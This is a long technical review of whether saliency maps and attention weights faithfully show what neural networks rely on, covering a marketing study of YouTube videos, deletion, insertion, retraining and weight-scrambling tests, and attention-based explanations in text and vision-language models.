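None of these competing models is interpretable by design, so comparing newer black boxes with older ones can't show whether an interpretable model would have predicted worse. Rajaram and Manchanda rely on three earlier marketing studies, which used other data, for the premise that hand-picked features predict worse.

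They could have tested the claim themselves by regressing the real outcomes on all the features they had already computed for the interpretation, such as brand mentions, seconds of music and sizes of people in the frame. A person can understand these features, so this regression was the natural comparison. They report only a small part of it, a model with two yes-or-no variables for whether a brand appears in the first or second half of the transcript. This model predicted sentiment correctly for 58% of the test videos, compared with 70% for BERT with the whole transcript. The result doesn't show how close a fuller set of readable features would have come, and studies of models built to be interpretable are better evidence on that.

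They did compare a simple model with complicated ones at one stage, when combining the predictions for views. Ridge regression had an error of 1.11, slightly lower than a deep neural network's 1.13 and much lower than the errors of two methods based on decision trees. Using the simple model at this stage therefore lost no accuracy, but the system as a whole still wasn't interpretable, because the regression's inputs included predictions from deep networks.

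### What interpretability changed before training

The guarantee that accuracy stays the same covers only what happens after training. Several of the study's design choices came earlier.

Rajaram and Manchanda added the attention component to the sound network before training, and it took part in every prediction, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. Adding it cut the error in log views from 2.19 to 1.97 and raised accuracy on sentiment from 64% to 65%. This is better evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy than the guarantee that post-hoc explanations leave predictions unchanged, because adding the component could have reduced accuracy. But it is one result on one dataset. Inspecting the attention weights in BERT and the gradients in the image network, by contrast, did not affect either network's predictions.

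Rajaram and Manchanda also chose to train a separate network for each of the five outcomes. A single network that predicts all five can sometimes learn more from a small dataset, because the outcomes share information. They decided against this partly because it would have stopped them from interpreting each outcome separately. They also point out that the outcomes are only weakly to moderately correlated, so there may have been little to gain, but they didn't measure the difference. Explaining a network after training is supposed to make this kind of concession to interpretability unnecessary.

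The choice that mattered most was to keep the modalities separate until the final regression. In the kettle example, neutral words score 0 in a neutral voice and +1 in a weary one, while praise scores −2 and +3. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. A network that gets only the words can do no better than predict their average score, which is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for neutral words and (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 for praise. It predicts the same score for both, so the words look irrelevant. A network that gets only the voice predicts −1 for a neutral voice and +2 for a weary one.

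The regression can then use only the voice. It gives the sarcastic review 2 points instead of 3, and sincere praise −1 instead of −2. A deep network would do no better than the regression, because the text network's prediction no longer shows whether the words were praise. Rajaram and Manchanda take the success of ridge regression as a sign that its inputs have no substantial non-linear interactions. That may be true of the predictions the regression receives, but words and voice could interact strongly without those predictions showing it.

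The separation also means that each map describes a network with a single modality, so none can show a cross-modal interaction. Nor do the maps explain the system that predicts best. The brand finding describes the caption network, which predicts sentiment with 70% accuracy, whereas the ridge regression achieves the 75%.

Rajaram and Manchanda acknowledge the lost interactions in a version from November 2023, and compare their system with one that mixes the modalities during training. The mixed model was 69% accurate on sentiment, against 74% for the ridge regression. But to save computing time, the mixed model started from fixed vectors from the pre-trained networks, while the separate networks could adapt to the raw data. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. They estimate that training a mixed model on the raw data would have taken years on a university's hardware.

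The mixed model gives some reason to think that little accuracy was lost. When Rajaram and Manchanda shuffled the captions between videos, its accuracy on sentiment fell from 69% to 52%. Shuffling the sound or the frames left it at 69%. The model's sentiment predictions therefore hardly depended on any combinations of words and sound it had learned.

### Predictions stand in for viewers

Step two measures whether brand mentions go with the sentiment the network predicted, not the sentiment of the actual comments. Rajaram and Manchanda explain that the two steps fit together because attention weights influence the predictions. This is the right choice for explaining a network, but their advice to brands is about viewers, and the caption network's predictions are wrong for three in ten test videos.

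Predictions also vary less erratically than real comments, which depend on many things that aren't in the transcript, such as a quarrel between fans. The network's output can't reflect these, so an association with the predictions can look stronger and more significant than the same association with real comments. The tiny model with two brand variables predicted actual sentiment and scored 58%, against 50% for guessing. This suggests that the link with brand mentions exists in the comments too but is modest.

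### How the claim changed

The paper has gone through six versions, the latest from May 2025. In January 2023, Rajaram and Manchanda replaced the abstract's sentence about avoiding a trade-off with a description of a framework that "accomplishes both goals of prediction and interpretation". This claim is milder, since a method can achieve both goals and still give up some accuracy. In the body of the November 2023 version, they repeat the stronger claim that the interpretable models don't compromise on predictive ability, but they still compare those models with standard networks rather than readable models.

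The analysis changed along with the wording. Rajaram and Manchanda dropped views as an outcome because YouTube's recommendations could distort them, and replaced EfficientNet-B7 with an older image network, VGG-16. They trained each text and sound network 50 times and each image network 25 times, because each run can reach a different solution. They also interpreted the networks on all 1,620 videos, including those used for training. In 2020 they had used only the test videos, because they expected those findings to be more likely to hold for new videos.

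The brand finding survived these changes. For the first 30 seconds, 42.5% of brands had both extra attention and lower predicted sentiment, about twice as many as had extra attention and higher predicted sentiment. Other findings did not survive. In 2020, larger images of people were associated with more predicted comments. In 2023, they were associated with more likes, while the link with comments was significant in only 64% of the runs, below the 80% that Rajaram and Manchanda now required. The videos were the same, so a marketer's conclusion about the effect of showing a larger face would have depended on the choice of network, frames and test.

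Rajaram and Manchanda also became more cautious about causal claims. In the 2020 abstract, they refer to "plausible causal relationships". In the later version, they warn that a spurious association can pass both steps by coincidence, and they use psychological and marketing theory as a further check. In both versions, they say that the method doesn't guarantee causality and recommend field experiments.

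In the later version, Rajaram and Manchanda add simulations that keep the real videos but replace an outcome with invented numbers that depend on one known feature. The method should find this feature and reject the rest. It did well with sound. When they made comments per view fall by 0.5 on the log scale for each unit of music, the method estimated a fall of 0.47 and rejected every other sound.

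For text, they made brand mentions raise the ratio of likes to dislikes, while emotional words had no effect. The method found the effect of brand mentions and narrowly rejected emotional words, which drew extra attention in 78% of the runs, below the 80% cut-off.

The images were hardest. Only the size of people in the frame affected the invented outcome, but the gradients in step one flagged 10 of the 12 features tested. Step two removed seven of these, leaving people, animals and clothing, and estimated the effect for people at 0.13 instead of the true 0.25. Two standard statistical methods for selecting features did worse, as one missed people and the other picked six wrong features. An ordinary regression on the predictions did most of the filtering, and the saliency maps contributed little. The false result for animals also casts doubt on one finding from the real videos, that larger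 animals on screen go with more likes per dislike.

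## How is the faithfulness of a saliency map tested?

Rajaram and Manchanda could check their method on invented outcomes because they knew which feature mattered. Researchers don't know this for an ordinary prediction, so they test maps indirectly. They damage the input where the map is brightest, randomize the network's weights to see whether the map changes, or train a network so that they know in advance what it will rely on.

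### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the most common test its current form in the paper that introduced RISE. Their deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of their saliency scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the probability falls early. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise early.

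The score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average probability over all steps. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an image with four regions. Removing the regions one at a time in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.175. Removing them in another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.45. A lower deletion score is better, so the first map does better on this test.

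A good deletion score shows that the output is sensitive to the highlighted pixels, but the reason is less clear. The network was probably never trained on photos with grey holes, so the predicted probability may fall because the deletion removed evidence or because the altered image is unlike the training data.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the deletion score depends on what replaces the removed pixels. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and replaced the pixels with noise, a single colour, local averages and other values. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed with the replacement. This problem arises even for a plain weighted sum. With weights of 3 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 5, setting each input to zero changes the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the input of 5 looks more important. Adding random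 noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the input of 1 looks more important. They also prove that for such sums, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score when removed inputs are set to zero, while the plain gradient gets it when noise is added.

Insertion rankings hardly changed with the fill, but this stability is misleading because insertion starts from an image of only fill and accumulates 80% of its score while the image is still very unlike a normal photo. Maps score well mostly by getting the network out of this state quickly. Deletion accumulates 80% of its score on images that are still fairly normal. No fill in the study both removed the information and kept the images normal, and most fills made the network confidently predict some class even when they covered the whole image.

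The two tests also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards sharp maps, because removing a few well-chosen pixels can break a prediction, and insertion rewards spread-out maps, which restore useful context along with the object. The effect can be large. When *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared eleven existing methods on the classifier ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. Reporting only one of these scores would make it look like either the best or the worst of the eleven methods.

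### When a method optimises its own test

Some newer methods search directly for rankings that score well. Gu and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.935 on yes-or-no questions about objects in photos, compared with 0.765 and 0.775 for two methods that don't search. Their method picks regions by the model's output on masked images, and insertion measures the same output on similar images. The higher score therefore shows that the search works, but it is weak evidence that the maps are more faithful. On one image classifier, starting a greedy search from their sampled regions raised its insertion score from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened its deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072.

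In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce maps with high insertion scores. They prove that the ranking with the best score also gives the best set of pixels at every size, if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition fails when, for example, region A alone gives a probability of 0.6, more than B or C alone, but B and C together give 0.9 and A with either of them gives 0.7. The best single region is then A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

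Zhang and McMillan optimised saliency maps for the insertion score to see what kind of map scores highly. On ResNet-50 their maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, but they consisted of scattered fragments. They then ran the same optimisation on a black image, targeting a particular class. Across six networks, the optimisation produced that class in 93 to 100% of cases, although a black image contains nothing to recognise.

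Zhang and McMillan also switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the intact photo. Existing methods then kept 38 to 46% of their insertion scores on ResNet-50, while the optimised maps kept 82%, mostly because they produced the same prediction through other channels. The optimised maps also had the worst deletion score in the comparison. When Zhang and McMillan blocked any step that moved the internal activations away from their original values, the insertion score fell to 0.590, still above every existing method, and the black image triggered the class in only 0.1% of cases. A faithful map can therefore get a high insertion score, but a high score alone doesn't show that a map is faithful.

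### Removing and retraining

Training a network on damaged images makes them familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test that does this, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset and train a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels held information that it couldn't find elsewhere. The test takes a lot of compute because the paper's procedure trains five networks for each method at each level of removal.

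Some popular methods do badly on faithfulness tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used small photos in ten classes. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone.

This counts against integrated gradients less than it seems to, because ROAR uses the accuracy of one network to evaluate the maps of another. For the X-ray classifier that recognised a collapsed lung by a medical tube, a faithful map highlights the tube. If researchers remove the tube from every image and retrain, the new network may learn to use the lung itself and be just as accurate, so the map fails the test despite being faithful. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges a version of this problem, in which several features are completely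 redundant and accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Retraining can also make a map look worse, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels (*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, 2019). For example, removing exactly the cat from a photo leaves a cat-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a hole's shape alone can reveal the class and severely distort the score. It proposes ROAD, which fills the holes less conspicuously and needs no retraining. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps. This fits the 2021 experiment with small photos, where smoothing one method's maps brought its result level with Grad-CAM's, even though smoothing can't add information about what the network relied on.

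### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training a network so that they control what determines its output. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a backdoor, a pattern that makes the network output a chosen class whenever it appears. A faithful map for that class should highlight the pattern. The test can then replace the pattern with the original pixels, which contain almost no information about the chosen class, so it largely avoids the leak that affects ROAR.

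A method that passes has found a known cause, which neither deletion nor ROAR can establish. But a planted pattern is usually compact and sufficient on its own, so a method that finds it may still fail on a sarcastic review, where the evidence lies in a combination of words and voice. Lyu and colleagues planted a combination when they tested DIME on random vectors, and plain LIME mixed its effect with the separate effects of its parts. Researchers also have to check that the network learned the planted pattern, since it may have learned a shortcut instead.

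### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by damaging the network and leaving the image unchanged. They suspected that some maps hardly depended on the network. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

The main experiment replaced the network's learned weights with random values, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and continuing until none were left. It recomputed the map after each step and compared it with the original. A map that shows what the network learned should change a great deal.

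Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Because the maps from these two methods barely depend on what the network has learned, they can't help anyone find a fault in what it learned.

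When Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network's layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and with signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black background with a value of zero gets no attribution whatever the weights are, and the shape of a white digit on it survives. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily mistake them for explanations of a working network.

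A related test used a network trained on shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing about what makes a zero.

Passing these tests proves only that a map depends on the learned weights or labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, even though its maps would be noise.

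Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing a sanity check also proves less than it seems to. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should rely on it. A random network may also respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. The two networks could then have similar maps that are both correct.

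Some tests use tasks designed so that the right map for a trained network would look different from the map for a random one. In one task, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

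A third task paired photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photo in each pair determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both. The trained network was only about 77% accurate, so the "correct" map is less certain than for the digits. Yona and Greenfeld also illustrate their results with example maps, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned about relying on visual impressions. Still, the examples show that a method that fails the test on one task won't necessarily fail on others. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

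The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three object detectors and scored how much the saliency maps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the highest score in the study, and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation sets nothing to zero and works like a plain gradient. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend running the test for each combination of model and method.

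More recent papers use the test more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check because of known problems with randomising from the output downwards. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the measure of similarity. After scrambling, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which suggests almost no change. But the brightest tenth of its patches overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10. Smooth maps with no negative values nearly always have high cosine similarity. For instance, maps with scores of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 5, 5 have a similarity of 0.99 but different brightest patches. The result is clearer when the measures agree, as in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), where scrambling left a cosine similarity of 0.357 and an overlap of 0.042.

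### Deletion in sound and video

Most of these tests were developed for image classifiers. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapt deletion to models that answer questions about recordings, videos and documents. Cutting a second out of a recording would shift everything after it, so they replace it with silence, or with black frames in a video. They keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how far its log-probability falls. They then subtract the average fall after hiding the same number of random seconds. The subtraction matters because silence itself can disturb a model. Cascone and colleagues found that silence and black frames together raised the score of one model's original words.

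Hiding the parts that the saliency method ranked highest did more damage than hiding random parts, for all three models and all three kinds of input. With Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the extra drop per token was 0.077 for sound but only 0.016 for video, where neighbouring seconds show much the same thing. A faithful map therefore scores lower on this test when the evidence is redundant.

Yan and colleagues also check whether a map is specific to one sentence of the answer. One simple method picks the seconds of sound that most resemble the sentence. Hiding them lowered the sentence's log-probability by 0.031 more than hiding random seconds did, but by only 0.005 more than it lowered that of the other sentences. The method had found sound that mattered to the whole answer, though without the second comparison it would have seemed to explain that sentence in particular.

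### AnswerMap's comparison

The main recent comparison for vision-language models, from September 2026, compares *AnswerMap* with older methods. *AnswerMap* shows a model one strip of an image at a time, covering eight rows and eight columns. For each strip, the model is prompted to say whether the thing in the user's query is present, and the method records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". A cell's score is its row's probability times its column's, so a cell in a row that scores 0.9 and a column that scores 0.8 gets 0.72.

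The multiplication can give high scores to empty areas. If the query matches one object at the top left and another at the bottom right, both rows and both columns score highly, and so do the two empty corners. A variant multiplies a map from a three-by-three grid by one from a five-by-five grid, which gives a sharper result with the same amount of computation.

In the agreement test, the model points at the object that a written description refers to, and the test checks whether the map is bright there. The AUC is the probability that the map is brighter in the cell the model pointed at than in a random cell, so chance is 0.5. The deletion test takes questions the model answered correctly, covers the eight of 64 image cells where the map is brightest with grey, and counts how often the answer changes. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL 4B. RefCOCOg contains descriptions of objects in photos,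 TextVQA contains questions about text in photos, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

| Method | Agreement, RefCOCOg (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AnswerMap* | 0.85 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Relevance method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
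| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random map or region | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The 0.85 comes from the variant with two grids. The deletion results are for the grid of eight, which scores 0.82.

AnswerMap ranks first in every column, but its developers designed both tests. The agreement test suits it particularly well because both depend on the model locating an object. For AnswerMap, the model says which strips contain the object, and for the test, it points to the object. Occlusion measures necessity instead. The model's points also fell inside the human-drawn box around the object 94.5% of the time, so for this model, agreeing with the model is nearly the same as agreeing with people. A map could therefore score well by being plausible rather than faithful.

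*AnswerMap* tested TAM under different conditions from the other methods, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with theirs. In the agreement test, the model first had to name the object so that TAM had a word to explain. In the deletion test, TAM explained the model's answer, while the other methods worked from the question. Attention had an advantage because the researchers chose its best layer partly on examples that they also used for scoring. It still scored below chance, which raises the question of whether attention has any connection with correct answers.

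On the deletion test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness, AnswerMap leads occlusion by only 4.6 percentage points on Qwen3-VL 4B and by less than one point on each of the three other models. AnswerMap's clearer advantage is speed, since it takes about a quarter as long as occlusion.

Even the deletion test doesn't isolate the effect of losing evidence. The researchers separated out the questions that the model still answered correctly with the whole image deleted. Covering AnswerMap's region changed 22% of these answers, although the model didn't need the image for them. Evidently, a partly covered image misled the model on some questions that it answered correctly with no image. Among questions that did need the image, covering the region changed 57.4% of answers.

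They also tested whether the map could help the model by giving it a close-up of the region the map marked as brightest. This corrected half of the 42 wrong answers in a set of 500 questions, but a random close-up corrected 38%. The map's close-up also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

Another test can rank saliency methods differently. In AnswerMap's deletion test on TextVQA, deleting the region that attention rollout highlighted changed 9.5% of the answers, hardly more than deleting a random region. Yuan and colleagues measured insertion on a larger model from the same family and kept the model's written reasoning fixed. On one of their six benchmarks, rollout scored 0.539, compared with 0.600 for their own method and 0.497 for the worst of the eight methods. The models, questions and tests all differ, so neither result refutes the other.

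### Checks before relying on a map

Someone who wants to rely on a map can run three inexpensive checks on their own model and data.

The most useful test is a random control. Researchers cover the region that the map ranks highest, then cover several random regions of the same size, and compare how often the answer changes. Covering AnswerMap's top-ranked region changed 53% of the answers on TextVQA, which is informative because covering a random region changed only 8%. The random regions should also be similar in shape to the top-ranked one, since eight scattered holes damage an image differently from one solid block.

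Scrambling the weights shows whether the map depends on what the model learned. The test works best when it compares the maps' rankings or brightest patches and uses images with several objects, so that a correct map has something to leave out. Users of a closed model can't scramble its weights, but they can keep the query and swap in a different image, as in AnswerMap. The map should then stop matching the original image. This check is weaker because an edge detector would pass it.

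The last check is to repeat the deletion with more than one baseline input. In AnswerMap's comparison, using a blur fill instead of grey changed each TextVQA result in the table by at most 0.6 points, so the order of the methods doesn't depend on the fill. The two fills may well give different results for a single image, as they did for the lemon tree, and the difference is a clue to the kind of detail the model relied on.

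## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

The case for interpretability without lost accuracy rests partly on attention weights. Rajaram and Manchanda, for instance, took extra attention weight on brand names as a sign that their network relied on those names. A year earlier, three papers had tested this kind of inference on text classifiers and reached different conclusions.

### Different weights, same prediction

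Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry information from one word to the next. Their networks processed each text in both directions and produced a vector for every word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the network used that average to make its prediction.

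Faithful attention weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace tested this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb movie reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with occlusion scores. Gradients and occlusion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65.

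They also expected that different weights would produce a different prediction. To test this, they kept the word vectors of a trained network fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative review, the network put heavy weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They then found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in their datasets, almost completely different weights gave nearly the same prediction.

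Suppose, for example, that a recurrent network has spread the evidence in a review across three word positions, so that their vectors would give complaint scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 on their own. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a combined score of 3.07, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 2.93. If the evidence had stayed at the first position, with scores of 3, 0 and 0, the same change of weights would have reduced the combined score from 2.4 to 0.3.

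The experiment shows that the last step of these networks often produces nearly the same output whichever positions it reads from. It doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant, since the word may have influenced every vector before the attention layer averaged them. But it does undermine the heatmap, which displays each weight on a word although the weight applies to a vector that may describe the whole sentence.

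### Removing what attention ranks highest

Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors by importance, regardless of where the information in those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

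In tests on classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. This is some evidence that attention weights reflect what the model relied on. However, in about 84–90% of cases for the models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision. This may be partly due to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal the topic.

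Redundancy affects any ranking, so Serrano and Smith compared several. They removed vectors from most to least important until the decision changed, which should happen early if the ranking is good. One alternative to attention ranked the vectors by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose vectors mix information from several words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. High attention was therefore some evidence of importance in all these models, but gradients from the same network were often better evidence.

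### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations Jain and Wallace reported but objected to their use of altered weights. In a working network, a trained component computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any single network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

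In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. On a dataset of news articles, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news datasets from the rest of the study. Equal weights made more difference for recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, lowering the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

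Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, one such network's attention differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale where 0.693 means no overlap, and its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. So Jain and Wallace's observation holds for this dataset even without bypassing any component. It was harder to reproduce on the diabetes task, where a similar difference in attention lowered the F1 score to 0.690.

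In their last test, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores with different sets of weights. SST consists of single sentences from movie reviews, and the anaemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
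| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than its own did, while the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of movie reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words. That seems right, but a word can be informative in general without being what a particular network relied on. The adversary's weights might even correctly show what the adversary relied on, if its recurrent part had moved the evidence to the positions it attends to. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also points out that researchers can't tell whether very different weights are a false explanation or a second valid one unless they know which explanations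 are plausible for the dataset.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries that produced different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which attention agreed with other measures of importance on tasks with two texts, but wasn't faithful on tasks with one text. This would be encouraging for vision-language models, because a question about an image is also a pair of inputs. But in Jain and Wallace's tests, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.20 for questions about news articles, lower than for movie reviews.

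### Attention sinks

Vision-language models have dozens of attention layers, each with many heads, and much of the weight goes to parts of the image that are irrelevant to the answer. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 gives high weights to the same few irrelevant patches, which the paper calls visual attention sinks, whether it is processing the word "knife" or the word "cup".

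A patch's vector in LLaVA-1.5 7B has 4,096 numbers, and in a sink, one or both of two particular numbers are extremely large. Kang and colleagues class a token as a sink if the larger of the two is at least 20 times the vector's root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its numbers. The marker at the start of a text shows the same pattern, and language models are known to give it a lot of attention although it means very little. The two positions are the same in LLaMA-2, the language model that LLaVA-1.5 is built on, so the sinks seem to come from the language model rather than the picture.

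Removing the sink patches did not significantly change the quality of the model's answers. A patch with a high weight can have little effect because an attention head multiplies the weight by a transformed version of the patch's vector, which may be short. If a sink has a weight of 0.6 and its transformed vector has a length of 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.06. If a patch showing the knife has a weight of 0.1 and its transformed vector has a length of 2, it adds a vector of length 0.2. On a heatmap of the weights, the sink would be six times as bright as the knife, although it contributes less than a third as much.

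Sinks are easy to filter out once their signature is known. Kang and colleagues also moved attention from the sinks to other image patches in heads that focus on the image, and this improved results on a range of tasks without retraining. The weights on those patches evidently affect the answers. Sinks may also partly explain why raw attention scored below chance in *AnswerMap*'s agreement test.

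### Sharp attention doesn't mean a correct answer

People often treat a sharply focused attention map as a sign that the model's answer is reliable. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues tested this in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (May 2026) on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to the image patches across all heads, then measured in two ways how focused the result was.

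One measure counts the separate bright areas on the map beyond the first. The other is entropy, which is low when a few patches get most of the weight:

H = −Σ m log m

Here m is each patch's share of the attention. Four patches with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

Across 3,090 questions, whether the answer was correct had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of extra bright areas and −0.012 with entropy. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Combining the three models doesn't seem to have hidden a relationship, because neither measure predicted correctness better than chance for any of them on yes-or-no questions about objects.

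The attention maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct, but their sharpness doesn't reveal it. Mann and colleagues trained a network to predict correctness from LLaVA's maps across all 32 layers, and it scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 72.5% of the time. A similar predictor that used the model's internal vectors from the best layer did so 95.6% of the time.

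*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same experiments, with the same correlations for the same 3,090 questions, so it doesn't count as an independent replication.

These correlations are not evidence that attention is unfaithful. Mann and colleagues describe LLaVA attending only to a chair and then answering "No" when asked whether there is a chair. The attention map may still be faithful, since the model could have relied on the chair's patches and misinterpreted them. Serrano and Smith likewise count an explanation of a wrong answer as faithful if it identifies what mattered to the model. Conversely, questions such as "Is this a rainy day?" can be answered from the whole scene, so scattered attention may accurately show what the model relied on for a correct answer. If a model always relied on the patches it attended to but misinterpreted them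 half the time, its attention would show exactly what it relied on but would not help predict its mistakes.

### Masking the attended regions

To find out whether a model relied on the regions it attended to, researchers have to change those regions. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because covering any 30% of an image could lower accuracy and they report no comparison with random masks. The test also changes the patches rather than the attention weights, so it can show that the patches mattered but not how their information reached the answer.

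*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a stronger result from Qwen3-VL 8B with an added visual grounder, a separate component for looking at the image. The model writes down something to check, such as the position of an object, and the grounder uses attention to gather relevant information from the image. The grounder condenses this information into 32 vectors, which the model uses to write its next reasoning step.

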